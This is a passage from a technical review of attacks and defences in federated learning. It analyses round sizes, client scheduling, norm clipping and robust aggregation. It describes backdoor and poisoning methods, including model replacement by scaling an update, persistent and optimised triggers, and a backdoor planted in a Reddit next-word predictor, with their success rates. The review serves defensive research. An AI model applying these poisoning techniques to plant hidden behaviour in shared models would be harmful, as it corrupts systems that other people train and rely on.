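where σ² is the random noise in each client's gradients, *E* is the number of training steps that a client takes per round, and ζ² measures how much honest clients' data differ. More local steps average out the noise, provided that the step size is small enough. They do nothing about ζ², so with non-identical data some error remains however long training lasts.

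The error term includes the factor *b*/*N*, which makes it large in a round that is only just safe. Suppose the server draws 20 of 100 clients, ten of whom are malicious. An average round contains two attackers, but to be 99% sure that none of 1,000 rounds contains more than *b* attackers, the server has to set *b* to 8. The factor *b*/*N* is then 40%, although only 10% of all clients are malicious. The share of attackers varies less in larger rounds, so the server can set *b*/*N* closer to the true share.

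Allouah and colleagues therefore give another, larger size, beyond which *b*/*N* is already proportional to β and extra clients hardly improve the error:

$$N_{\text{enough}}=\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-\beta)^2},\frac{3}{\beta}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}\right\rceil+2$$

In one of their examples, 20% of 1,000 clients are malicious and training lasts 500 rounds. The minimum safe round size is then 57 clients, and returns diminish from 186, about a fifth of the clients. In a cell with 100 clients, the formula for the point of diminishing returns gives a number above 100, so every client the server can add still reduces the error bound. Ordinary federated averaging has no such point, because without attackers a larger round always reduces the leading error term.

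Allouah and colleagues tested the theory on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Their aggregation rule averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean. Over 500 rounds, training failed whenever the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57 for this case, about twice the number needed in the experiment.

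With 15 attackers instead, the formula gave 26 clients for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10, where training ran for 1,500 rounds. The server set its aggregation rule to tolerate 11 malicious updates out of 26 and 13 out of 29. The attacks included "a little is enough" and one in which attackers mimic an honest client. In further runs, increasing the number of local steps from 5 to as many as 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks, as expected from the σ²/*E* term. None of these runs modelled a radio link.

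The theory also needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, which the server has to guess. If the server assumes 10% when the true figure is 20%, it will select about 28 clients per round instead of the 60 that the formula requires.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that FedRo does not protect against small biases that add up over many rounds, as in the "a little is enough" attack. The usual remedy is momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, so that honest updates vary less and a steady bias stands out. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that momentum is impractical when the server rarely returns to the same client. That is true of a population of millions, but momentum should be much more useful in a cell where each client takes part in a fifth of the rounds.

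### What skewed selection does to the guarantee

All of these sizes assume that every client is equally likely to take part. If each of *m* malicious clients takes part with probability $p_B$ and each honest client with probability $p_H$, the expected malicious share of a round is about

$$\frac{m\,p_B}{m\,p_B+(K-m)\,p_H}$$

as Maric and Abbas point out. Selection by channel quality can easily make attackers more likely to take part, because they may sit close to the server or forge their reports. If ten attackers among 100 clients are three times as likely to take part as everyone else, their expected share rises from 10% to 25%. In a round of ten, the chance that they fill at least half the places then rises from 0.07% to roughly 8%. This figure comes from a binomial approximation, which overstates the risk somewhat because it ignores that each attacker can take only one place. Over 1,000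 rounds, the attackers would still have dozens of malicious majority rounds.

Doubling the round size to 20 clients does not restore the guarantee. Each attacker would take part in half of all rounds and each honest client in a sixth. All ten attackers would be selected together in about one round in 2,400, compared with one in 94 million under equal selection. The chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is about one in three. A server that ranks clients by speed, loss or reputation therefore cannot simply adopt a round size calculated for random draws.

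Robust aggregation depends on which updates arrive, so failed uploads can also skew a random draw. Suppose that the server picks 20 clients at random and 10% of them are malicious. If every attacker's upload arrives but half of the honest uploads fail because of weak signals or a deadline, the number of updates falls from 20 to about 11 and the malicious share rises to 18%.

### Thin rounds and buffering

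In some networks, the server cannot choose the size of a round at all. Satellites and drones, for example, are only within reach for short periods. Maric and Abbas model this by letting each client take part independently with probability *p*, so the number of updates varies from round to round. They call a round exposed if the malicious share reaches the limit τ that the aggregation rule can tolerate. The probability of exposure, ignoring empty rounds, is

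$$P_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\binom{K}{k}p^k(1-p)^{K-k}}{1-(1-p)^K}\;\sum_{i\ge\tau k}\frac{\binom{m}{i}\binom{K-m}{k-i}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

The first fraction is the chance that exactly *k* clients take part, and the inner sum is the chance that enough of those *k* are malicious. The example has 200 clients, 30 of them malicious, and a limit of 33%. When each client takes part 2% of the time, a round has four updates on average and 21% of rounds are exposed. At 3% participation, the formula gives about 16%.

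Lower participation does not always mean more exposure. If almost every round had only one client, exposure would be close to 15%, the malicious share of the population, because a round would be exposed exactly when that client was malicious.

An exposed round does not necessarily damage the model, so Maric and Abbas also simulated 300 rounds of training in which attackers reversed the sign of their updates and the server combined updates with a median. The error in the model's parameters fell below 0.001 at 30% participation, but at 3% it stayed around 0.01 and kept jumping.

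They tested two remedies at 3% participation. One was to discard every round with fewer than eight updates. The jumps disappeared, but training was much slower because only about one round in four has eight or more updates. The other was to buffer the updates from small rounds and combine them once there were at least eight. This made early progress about as fast as with no protection and avoided the later jumps.

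Eight updates are still very few, since about one in 53 random sets of eight from this population would be at least half malicious and so exposed even under the median's more generous limit. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives 37 clients per round for a 99% chance that a 300-round run with 15% malicious clients stays safe. With six updates arriving per round on average, the server would have to buffer for at least six rounds to collect that many, and the oldest updates would come from a model several rounds out of date.

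A buffer also needs to count clients instead of updates. Otherwise, an attacker in range for several rounds in a row could fill several of the eight places. The server can prevent this by keeping only the latest update from each client, as long as attackers cannot obtain extra identities.

### Limiting the damage with clipped differences

Other researchers accept that malicious majority rounds will happen and try to make them harmless. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, do this by having the server keep a running estimate $g_t$ of the gradient and let each round change the estimate only slightly. Most rounds work as follows:

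1. The server moves the model from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ using the current estimate.
2. Each chosen client computes the gradient on the same batch of its data at both models and sends the difference $d_i$.
3. The server shrinks any difference longer than a limit λ, combines the results with a robust rule *A*, and adds the outcome to its estimate:

$$g_{t+1}=g_t+A\big(\{\mathrm{clip}_\lambda(d_i)\}\big),\qquad \lambda=2L\,\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|$$

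The constant *L* describes how smooth the learning problem is, and an honest client's gradient changes by at most *L* times the distance the model moved. An uncompressed honest difference is therefore at most half the clipping limit, so clipping does not change it. Clipping holds attackers to the same limit even if they fill the whole round. The limit shrinks as the model converges and its steps get shorter.

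Small errors could still build up in the estimate, so with a small probability *p* the server holds a larger round instead. The chosen clients then compute the gradient over all their data, and the server replaces its estimate. This round must include enough clients that attackers cannot exceed the share the rule tolerates. With ten attackers and a rule that tolerates 40%, that means at least 25 clients.

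Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method works even if the server draws only one, possibly malicious, client in an ordinary round. The proof assumes smooth losses, a limit on how much honest clients' data differ, and an honest majority in the population. The guarantee still holds if malicious clients are often the majority in a round, but the server must then take smaller steps. If honest clients have different data, the remaining error can be as large as order ζ²/*p*. Allouah and colleagues criticise the factor of 1/*p* because *p* has to be about one divided by the number of examples per client to keep the amount of computation comparable with ordinary training, so the error bound can become very large.

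In the first experiment, 15 honest and five malicious clients all had the same data, and the server drew four clients per step. The attackers behaved honestly unless they were a majority of those four, which happens in about 3% of steps. When they had a majority, they pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model stayed stuck near the start without clipping but steadily approached the best solution with it. A reputation system would struggle to catch this attack, because the attackers behave honestly in about 97% of steps and would outvote the honest clients in the rest.

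The full method suits neural networks poorly, so Malinovsky and colleagues used a shortcut for handwritten digits. Clients send momentum, and the server clips the difference between each client's momentum and the previous combined update. On non-identical data with five of 20 clients malicious, each rule did at least as well with clipping as without it, and every rule without clipping failed under the push-back attack. They have no proof for this version. Malinovsky's dissertation, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026, under the spelling Malinovskii), analyses a version that avoids gradients over a client's full data.

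Neither the proofs nor the tests cover servers that favour some clients, which Malinovsky and colleagues leave as an open question. The limit on each change would still apply under skewed selection, but attackers that took part more often would have more chances to push the estimate in the same direction before the next large round corrected it.

### Counting the clients that are absent

Otsuka and colleagues make every round a full round by having the server remember the clients it did not choose. In their method, DeMoA, the server stores the latest momentum $m_i$ from each client. When it draws each client with probability *p*, it updates the stored values as follows:

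$$m_i^{t}=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1}+\alpha\,\nabla f_i & \text{if the server chose client } i\\(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\nabla f_i$ is the client's new gradient and α controls how much weight it gets. The server then applies the robust rule to the stored values of all clients, including those that sent nothing. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, they hold ten of the 100 stored values in every round, even if the latest draw selected only malicious clients. The fading factor is the same for every client. Otsuka and colleagues show that leaving absent clients' values unchanged would add noise.

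The method needs no extra radio time, but it must store one model-sized vector per client, which is easy for a cell of 100 clients and difficult for millions. The proof also assumes that every client takes part in the first round. The remaining error does not grow when fewer clients take part, unlike the error in Malinovsky and colleagues' bound.

The proof also limits the share of malicious clients, and the limit can be far below the 20% that Otsuka and colleagues tested. In their example, with α at its maximum and a typical value for the quality of the aggregation rule, the malicious share has to stay below 1/(600(1 − *p*)). At 10% participation that is under 0.2%, which allows no attackers among 100 clients. The limit rises as α gets smaller, and Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero when participation becomes very low. Still, it is not clear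 that the guarantee applies at 20%.

Otsuka and colleagues ran experiments with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and five kinds of attack. At 10% participation, attackers make up at least half of the received updates in about a fifth of rounds. Robust averaging and robust momentum without stored values both collapsed in the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data. The shortcut version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping usually avoided collapse but reached lower accuracy, and it was unstable with non-identical data. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings. It did badly with some aggregation rules, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to low participation and many attackers together exceeding what those rules can tolerate.

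The experiments did not include an attack designed against the stored values. A stored update keeps counting after the client has gone, which may be a weakness. If the server draws 20% of clients and α is 0.1, a stored value takes about 34 rounds to fade by half, so an attacker that reached its participation cap would keep influencing the model for some time. But the method should cope better with skewed selection than random rounds do, because frequent participation does not give an attacker more than one stored value. Distant honest clients would suffer instead, since their values would fade between rare uploads. The proof assumes that all clients have the same chance of selection, so it covers neither effect.

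### When the server receives only the sum

In over-the-air aggregation, each device adjusts its signal to cancel the effect of its own channel, and then all devices transmit at once. The server receives the weighted sum of the updates plus noise. Adding clients to a round takes almost no extra radio time. But the server never receives the individual updates, so it can't take a median, run Krum, clip one client's contribution or store a value for each client.

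*Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that divides the devices into groups and gives each group its own time slot, so the server receives one sum per group. As in FLTrust, the server compares each sum with an update computed from its own clean data and discards any group whose sum points in too different a direction.

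Grouping devices protects the model, but one attacker can spoil its entire group's contribution. Yao and colleagues simulated 40 devices, six of them malicious. If the server divides the devices at random into five groups of eight, about 28% of honest devices end up in a group without an attacker. With two groups of 20, the figure is about 1%. More groups preserve more honest updates, but each group needs its own transmission slot. A median over the groups would need more than 12 of them, because the six attackers could be in six different groups and the affected groups must be a minority. That many slots would use up much of the time that simultaneous transmission saves.

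Yao and colleagues' method, FedSAC, tries to put the attackers together in one group. A device gains reputation when its group passes the check and loses it when the server discards the group. After ten rounds, the server treats the six devices with the lowest reputation as malicious and gives them zero weight. It then sorts the devices by channel strength relative to weight and cuts the list into groups, which places all the suspects together. If it identifies the attackers correctly and uses two groups, 20 of the 34 honest devices are in a clean group, instead of almost none.

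On CIFAR-10, FedSAC was about 6–7% more accurate than random grouping under three simple attacks and needed 54–68% fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy. With training time fixed on MNIST, FedSAC did best with two groups, while random grouping did best with five.

The server has to know how many attackers there are, and it gives every member of a group the same credit or blame. An honest device that often shares a group with an attacker therefore loses reputation. This is most likely when the two have similar channels, because the server groups devices by channel strength. Yao and colleagues argue that attackers' scores still fall fastest over time, because their groups fail more often. However, their proof assumes that the server detects attackers more often than it wrongly rejects honest groups, and their simulated attackers did nothing to protect their reputations. An attacker that behaved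 well for the first ten rounds could start the adaptive phase with a good score and be grouped with honest devices.

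## How much harm a client can do with an equal share of rounds

Caps, trust scores and random draws all still let an attacker join some rounds. If each round selects 20 of 100 clients, an equal share is about 200 of every 1,000 rounds, and a malicious client can send a harmful update in all 200. Limiting it to that share protects the model only if those 200 updates, mixed with thousands of honest ones, do little damage.

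### One round was enough under plain averaging

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a client could plant a backdoor in a single round. They called the attack model replacement. Suppose that the attacker has a model *X* that works normally except on the inputs it wants to corrupt. Instead of sending the difference between *X* and the shared model, it sends *N* times that difference. The plain average of *N* updates then gives

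$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{N}\Big(N(X-w_t)+\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big)=X+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the shared model becomes almost identical to *X*.

In one test, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the server drew ten per round. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model label certain cars, such as green ones or those in front of a striped wall, as birds. After one enlarged malicious update, the model mislabelled almost all of these cars, and its accuracy on other images did not change. Training on the same poisoned images without enlarging the update did not plant the backdoor in one round.

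A second test trained a next-word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. An attacker controlling eight users achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Ordinary data poisoning needed at least 400 users to match that rate.

The backdoors faded as honest clients kept training, and how fast they faded depended on the trigger. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, probably because honest clients held more similar images. Even a poorly chosen trigger sentence kept working for more than 20 rounds.

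A participation cap cannot stop model replacement, because the attack needs only one round. At an equal share, the attacker would also get a chance every five rounds on average to restore a fading backdoor.

### What norm clipping changed

Model replacement depends on sending a very large update, which norm clipping prevents. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested the defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. The server replaced each update Δ with

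$$\mathrm{clip}_C(\Delta)=\frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\|\Delta\|/C)}$$

where *C* is the limit on length. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and used all of it.

With one attacker in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor. This hardly affected normal accuracy, because about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Each update counted for a thirtieth of the average, so the attacker could move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model helped.

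Sun and colleagues also compared two models of how often attackers take part. In one, a single attacker appeared at fixed intervals. In the other, the server drew clients at random from a population in which some were malicious. They matched the average attack rate, so that 3.3% malicious clients corresponded to one attacker per round and 0.33% to one every ten rounds. The attack was only slightly more effective on the fixed schedule. It weakened when fewer than 1% of clients (one in a cell of 100) were malicious.

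These results suggested that clipping and equal participation together might be a sufficient defence. However, Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who expected to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy under a norm limit.

### Attackers that the server seldom chooses

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, studied an attacker that chose updates that later honest training was unlikely to undo. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and the server clipped every update. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds of the first 500, and training continued without it until round 2,000.

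At the end of training, the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for a standard attack with the same rounds and norm limit. The attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, twice its equal share of 50, and in none after that. Over all 2,000 rounds, this was half its equal share of 200, so a cap on the whole-run average would have allowed the attack.

The attack worked well with fewer than 20 clients per round but needed more attack rounds when there were more than 20. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stopped it but noticeably reduced normal accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less but did not prevent the backdoor, although the backdoor faded sooner.

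Small malicious updates can also add up over many rounds and reduce the model's overall accuracy. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier untargeted attacks partly cancelled themselves out. In one test, more than 35% of the numbers in a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. When the attackers instead pushed in the same direction throughout, the model's error rate on CIFAR-10 under norm clipping rose from 35% to 90%, which is no better than guessing, and median aggregation did just as badly.

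Those tests had 1,200 honest clients and 240 malicious ones, a larger malicious share than most real systems are likely to face. The attack still defeated six of the eight defences Xie and colleagues tried when only about 5% of clients were malicious.

They also varied the fraction of clients that the server chose per round from 1% to 100%, and the attack worked about equally well throughout. This would be expected if an attacker's share of the updates matters more than its number of turns. Choosing fewer clients per round gives each attacker fewer turns, but it cuts the honest clients' turns by the same proportion, so the malicious share of all updates stays at one-sixth. Likewise, a fair scheduler gains no protection just by making every client take part less often.

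### What recent tests found

*BackFed* tested attackers with an equal share of rounds. Ten of 100 clients were malicious, and the server chose ten clients at random each round. The attackers poisoned every update they sent during a 300-round window, so on average one update in ten was malicious. The table gives the backdoors' success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the window.

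| Attack | Plain average | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized updates in a single round | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Repeated, fixed trigger | 58.2 | 48.9 |
| Repeated, trigger split among the attackers | 37.8 | 9.5 |
| Repeated, unusual natural images as the trigger | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Clipping eliminated the single oversized attack but had little effect on most of the repeated ones. Participation was already equal in this test, so scheduling could not have reduced the attackers' influence further without identifying them.

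The split trigger, in which each attacker taught the model one piece of the pattern, was the exception. It had looked strong in earlier work where all the attackers took part in the same rounds. It was much weaker when the server chose them at random, and it recovered when *BackFed* had them take part together again. This supports using schedulers that stop colluders from choosing their rounds, although few attacks depend on such coordination.

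The two optimised triggers exploit weaknesses that the model already has. Such a trigger could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any attacker had sent a poisoned update. Limits on participation or update size cannot prevent that part of the harm.

Other studies varied how often the attackers took part. *POLAR* (2025) reports that longer intervals between attacks lowered the success rate of every backdoor it tested. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that spacing attacks out could make a backdoor last longer. Continuous poisoning produced a stronger backdoor at first, but after the poisoning ended, the success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds, compared with 250 rounds after sparse poisoning.

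The two findings are compatible, since one concerns how strong a backdoor gets and the other how long it survives. A rule that forces a gap between a client's turns should therefore weaken an attack while it is going on, but it may leave a backdoor that honest clients take longer to remove.

A client that takes part in only a few rounds can affect the model for the rest of training. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked only during a 100-round window, against a server that selected clients at random and had no defences. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a backdoor from a single malicious client lasted up to 1,200 rounds against the trimmed mean.

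How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on the honest clients' training settings. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, varied these settings while ten of 100 clients were malicious. When they raised the honest learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.05 to 0.5, the highest success rate an attacker could reach fell by 32 to 52 percentage points for three attacks, but by only 4 points for A3FL. Tuning several settings together reduced how long A3FL's backdoor lasted by up to 98.6% and lowered normal accuracy by 2.9 points.

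A tight clipping limit shrinks the attacker's updates, but it may also shrink honest updates, and larger honest updates overwrite a backdoor faster. A tight limit could therefore make a backdoor last longer, an effect few tests examine.

*Hammer and Anvil* suggests adding a repair step on the server, which needs clean data to retrain the shared model. Like clipping, retraining on 2,000 clean images (about 4% of the training set) failed on its own when one of the 20 clients was an attacker that knew all the honest updates. Three combinations of retraining with a filter for unusual updates withstood every attack tested, with up to eight of the 20 clients malicious.

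### Which settings are realistic

Many published attacks assume more participation than a fair scheduler would allow. Lachnit and Karame compared 15 papers. Eight made a fixed share of the clients malicious, and in four of these the share was a fifth or more. The other seven inserted an attacker at a fixed frequency, which was every round in four of them. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) explains that to be present in every round, an attacker must have compromised enough clients that the server always chooses at least one.

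Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that tests should draw clients at random, make only 1–10% of them malicious, and forbid attackers from enlarging their updates. They calculate that if the server draws ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker needs to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The chance that the server picks a particular client five rounds in a row is one in 100,000.

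When Chen and colleagues repeated known attacks with uneven data, slow devices and failed uploads, many became unstable, and several stopped working or visibly harmed normal accuracy. They conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Their server used plain averaging with no defence, so the conditions alone weakened the attacks. They also recommend averaging a backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training, because the final round's rate can be misleading.

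Their conditions suit a phone keyboard with random client selection better than a small wireless cell. Under random selection, a single client is very unlikely to be chosen five rounds in a row, but colluders can take turns. With ten colluders among 100 clients and 20 places per round, at least one is present in five consecutive rounds about 60% of the time. Under best-channel scheduling, a single client 100 metres from the server participates in 95% of rounds, so it would be present in five consecutive rounds about 77% of the time. The persistent attacker that Chen and colleagues call unrealistic is therefore realistic under that scheduling, even if it controls only one device.

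Clipping is not universal either. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, only three of which include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

### What a cap and a clipping limit guarantee together

A participation cap bounds a client's influence only if the server also fixes equal weights and clips updates. With all three, the most that a client's own updates can move the model over *T* rounds is

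$$\Big\|\sum_{t:\,k\in S_t}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{clip}_C(\Delta_k^t)\Big\|\le\frac{f\,T\,C}{N}$$

where *f* is the participation cap and *N* the number of places per round. The client takes part in at most *fT* rounds and moves the model by at most *C*/*N* each time.

With 100 clients, 20 places per round, 1,000 rounds and a cap of 0.2 on each client's share of rounds, one client can push the model a total distance of 10*C*, the same as ten full-length updates applied without averaging. A client that took part in every round could push it 50*C*. Ten colluding clients could push it 100*C* at the cap, or 500*C* if the server chose all ten every round.

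An attacker reaches the maximum only by pushing in the same direction every time. If a client's 200 updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and their total would be about $\sqrt{200}\,C/20$, or $0.7C$. A consistent attacker could push the model about 14 times as far with updates of the same length, and clipping would not prevent this because it limits only the length of each update.

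The bound also leaves out how honest clients' later training changes the effect, and how far an attacker can move the model does not determine how often a backdoor works. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the attacker took part in 100 rounds with ten places each, which also allows a total push of 10*C*. Two attacks with this allowance ended with success rates of about 60% and 20%. The optimised triggers in *BackFed* could succeed up to 60% of the time even when the attacker had not moved the model at all.

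Xie and colleagues point out that a small change in a model's parameters does not guarantee a small change in its error rate. Changes in some directions affect the error rate much more than others, and an attacker can search for those directions. Limiting the size of the change still prevents crude attacks such as model replacement and forces an attacker to use many rounds for other attacks. Limiting the probability of a backdoor also requires enough random noise for differential privacy, and Sun and colleagues added too little for a meaningful guarantee.

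### A direct test of scheduling

None of these studies ran the same attack under different wireless schedulers. AirTrojan came closest. Its backdoor rarely worked until the attackers forged their channel reports, but the forgery changed both the number and timing of malicious updates, so the result does not show which mattered.

A better experiment would allow the attackers the same total number of updates under random, capped and best-channel scheduling. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious, all five are close to the server, the server has 20 places per round, and every update has the same weight and clipping limit. Five attackers can never fill half a round, so rounds with a malicious majority could not explain any difference between the schedulers. The table shows how long each scheduler would take to admit 1,000 malicious updates.

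| Scheduler | Malicious updates per round | Rounds to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 on average | 1,000 |
| Best channel with a cap of 0.3 | up to 1.5 on average | 667 |
| Best channel without a cap | up to 5 | 200 |

All three attacks should end in the same round, so that honest clients have the same amount of time to undo the damage. The researchers would then measure the backdoor's peak success, how long it survives and the model's normal accuracy. They would also need a second set of runs without a budget, in which the attackers poison every update that the scheduler admits over the same 1,000 rounds.

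If the three schedulers gave similar results with equal budgets, only the number of malicious updates would matter, and a cap would help only as far as it reduced that number. If the slower attacks left longer-lasting backdoors, as *STAIN-FL* suggests they might, spreading out a client's turns would carry a risk that fairness schedulers currently ignore. The runs without a budget would show how much protection a cap gives in practice, and whether attackers held to an equal share can still plant a backdoor that lasts.

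## Whether a server can tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data

A participation cap or a random draw treats every client alike, so the server doesn't have to decide who is malicious. Trust-based selection depends on that decision, and if the server misjudges an honest client, it chooses that client less often in later rounds. Robust aggregation can also reject an honest update, but it judges updates afresh each round.

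It is hard for a server to tell an attacker from an honest client when clients hold non-identical data, because an honest client's update can then lie as far from the average as a malicious one.

### Why honest outliers look like attackers

Suppose ten clients take part in a round, and each sends an update of two numbers, one for common classes and one for a rare class. Eight clients hold only common classes and send (1, 0). An honest client that holds only the rare class sends (0, 1). An attacker that wants the model to fail on the rare class sends (0, −1).

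All ten updates have the same length. The honest outlier and the attacker both lie about 1.4 away from the other eight updates and at right angles to them, so a test of length, distance or direction from the majority cannot separate them. The median of each coordinate gives (1, 0), which does not help the model learn the rare class. The plain average is (0.8, 0), because the attacker's update cancels the only one that could have helped. To tell the two apart, the server needs examples of the rare class to test which direction improves the model on it.

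*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) reports this problem in a test with 20 clients that each held images of three of the ten handwritten digits. All clients took part in every round, and the attackers reversed the signs in their models. The server used Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, and assumed that half the clients were malicious. Accuracy was lower when 20% of clients were malicious than when 40% were.

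Otmani and colleagues explain that in the 20% case the attackers held half of the examples of digits 0, 1 and 2. The honest clients with the other half had models unlike everyone else's, so Multi-Krum never selected them, and the model got no examples of those three digits. The server's pessimistic assumption probably contributed, because if the server kept only half of the updates, it dropped at least six honest clients in every round to exclude four attackers.

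Their own method scores clients by usefulness instead of similarity. It estimates each client's Shapley value, a game theory measure that here means the average gain in accuracy when that client joins a group of others. The server drops the low scorers if they form a clearly separate cluster. The model stayed about as accurate as one trained without attackers, even when half the clients were malicious. However, the server needs test examples of every class. All clients also took part in every round, which a wireless server could seldom arrange.

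Scoring by usefulness can still exclude honest clients. In *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, Kuznetsov and Wang (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs with 50 clients holding an ordinary mix of classes, 30 honest clients holding skewed mixtures and 20 attackers who mislabelled their images. The server scored each client's updates by comparing them with one it computed from 500 images of its own, and added up the scores over 500 rounds. All 20 attackers ended with zero weight, but so did many of the 30 honest clients with skewed data. The final model was still more accurate than those of the three rival methods, so overall accuracy did not show that the server was ignoring many honest clients.

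### Correcting selfish clients instead of excluding them

Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FairRFL*, study selfish clients, which bend the shared model towards their own data without wanting to harm anyone else. A hospital with rare cases might be tempted to do this. If *K* clients have equal weights, a selfish client sends

$$\hat\Delta_s=\bar\Delta+\varphi K\,(\Delta_s-\bar\Delta)$$

where $\Delta_s$ is its honest update, $\bar\Delta$ is its estimate of the other clients' average update, and φ sets how selfish it is. At φ = 1/*K* the formula gives the honest update, and at φ = 1 it amounts to model replacement. The client estimates $\bar\Delta$ from recent changes in the shared model.

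Augello and colleagues argue that the server should not simply drop such clients, because the model would then work badly for everyone with similar data, including people who took no part in training. Their server instead tries to recover the honest update:

1. It measures the length of every update and finds the median length and the typical deviation from it.
2. It flags any update that exceeds the median length by more than 2.5 typical deviations.
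3. It mixes each flagged update with the median update, in proportions that bring the result to the median length, and uses the mixture in the average.

In their worked example with five clients, a selfish client whose honest update is (0.40, 0.90) sends (1.39, 1.47). The server flags this update because its length, 2.02, exceeds the limit of about 1.75. Mixing 45% of it with 55% of the median update gives (0.52, 0.96), which is close to the honest update.

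The tests used 50 clients with two classes each, up to 15 of them selfish. The table gives the percentage accuracy in recognising activities from motion sensors, with φ = 0.7. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across all clients, so a lower number means more equal accuracy.

| Method | Ordinary clients, none selfish | Ordinary clients, 15 selfish | Selfish clients | Spread with 15 selfish |
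|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.1 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 20.6 |
| More weight for clients with high loss (q-FFL) | 62.3 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 16.4 |
| Median | 53.5 | 37.7 | 43.7 | 16.9 |
| FairRFL | 61.3 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 15.6 |

On CIFAR-10, Augello and colleagues found that 15 selfish clients reduced ordinary clients' accuracy from 61.1% to 43.6% under plain averaging, while FairRFL kept it at 59.2%. They did not run a version that dropped the flagged clients, so they have not shown experimentally that exclusion does harm. With two classes per client, about ten clients held each of the ten classes, so dropping one selfish client would probably have done little harm, but dropping 15 might have done more.

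The server caught every selfish client at the chosen threshold. Augello and colleagues call the number of false alarms acceptable, but they report overall detection accuracy rather than a false-alarm rate. A false alarm does limited damage here because the server still uses the honest client's update after scaling it down and pulling it towards the median.

The test measures only an update's length, so it would pass both the attacker and the honest client with the rare class in the example above. If a malicious client sent an oversized update, the server would try to recover something useful from it and let part of the attack through. Correction therefore suits selfish clients much better than malicious ones, but the server cannot tell from an oversized update which kind of client sent it.

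Limiting participation may not be enough against selfish clients either. Augello and colleagues found that, without a defence, a single selfish client did considerable harm even when the server left it out of most rounds.

### Equal accuracy can make poisoning worse

The q-FFL row in the table shows a second difficulty. Giving more weight to clients with high loss should even out accuracy, but with 15 selfish clients it cut ordinary clients' accuracy to 18.9%, far below the plain average. (On CIFAR-10 it did much better, at 59.2%.)

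Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) had already described the conflict between fairness and robustness in *Ditto*. They call a model fair when its accuracy varies little across honest clients, and robust when its average accuracy on those clients stays high under attack. A client with unusual data has a high loss, and so does a client with poisoned data, because its false labels are hard to learn. Raising the weight of high-loss clients therefore gives both more influence. Robust aggregation may instead discard rare but informative updates, leaving the clients that sent them with a poor model.

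Li and colleagues measured accuracy on honest clients as the share of clients training on random labels grew. The table gives their results in per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The TERM method gives more weight to high-loss clients.

| Method | No attackers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91.1 | 89.7 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| TERM | 90.9 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 54.7 |
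| Each client trains alone | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Ditto | 94.3 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 90.7 |

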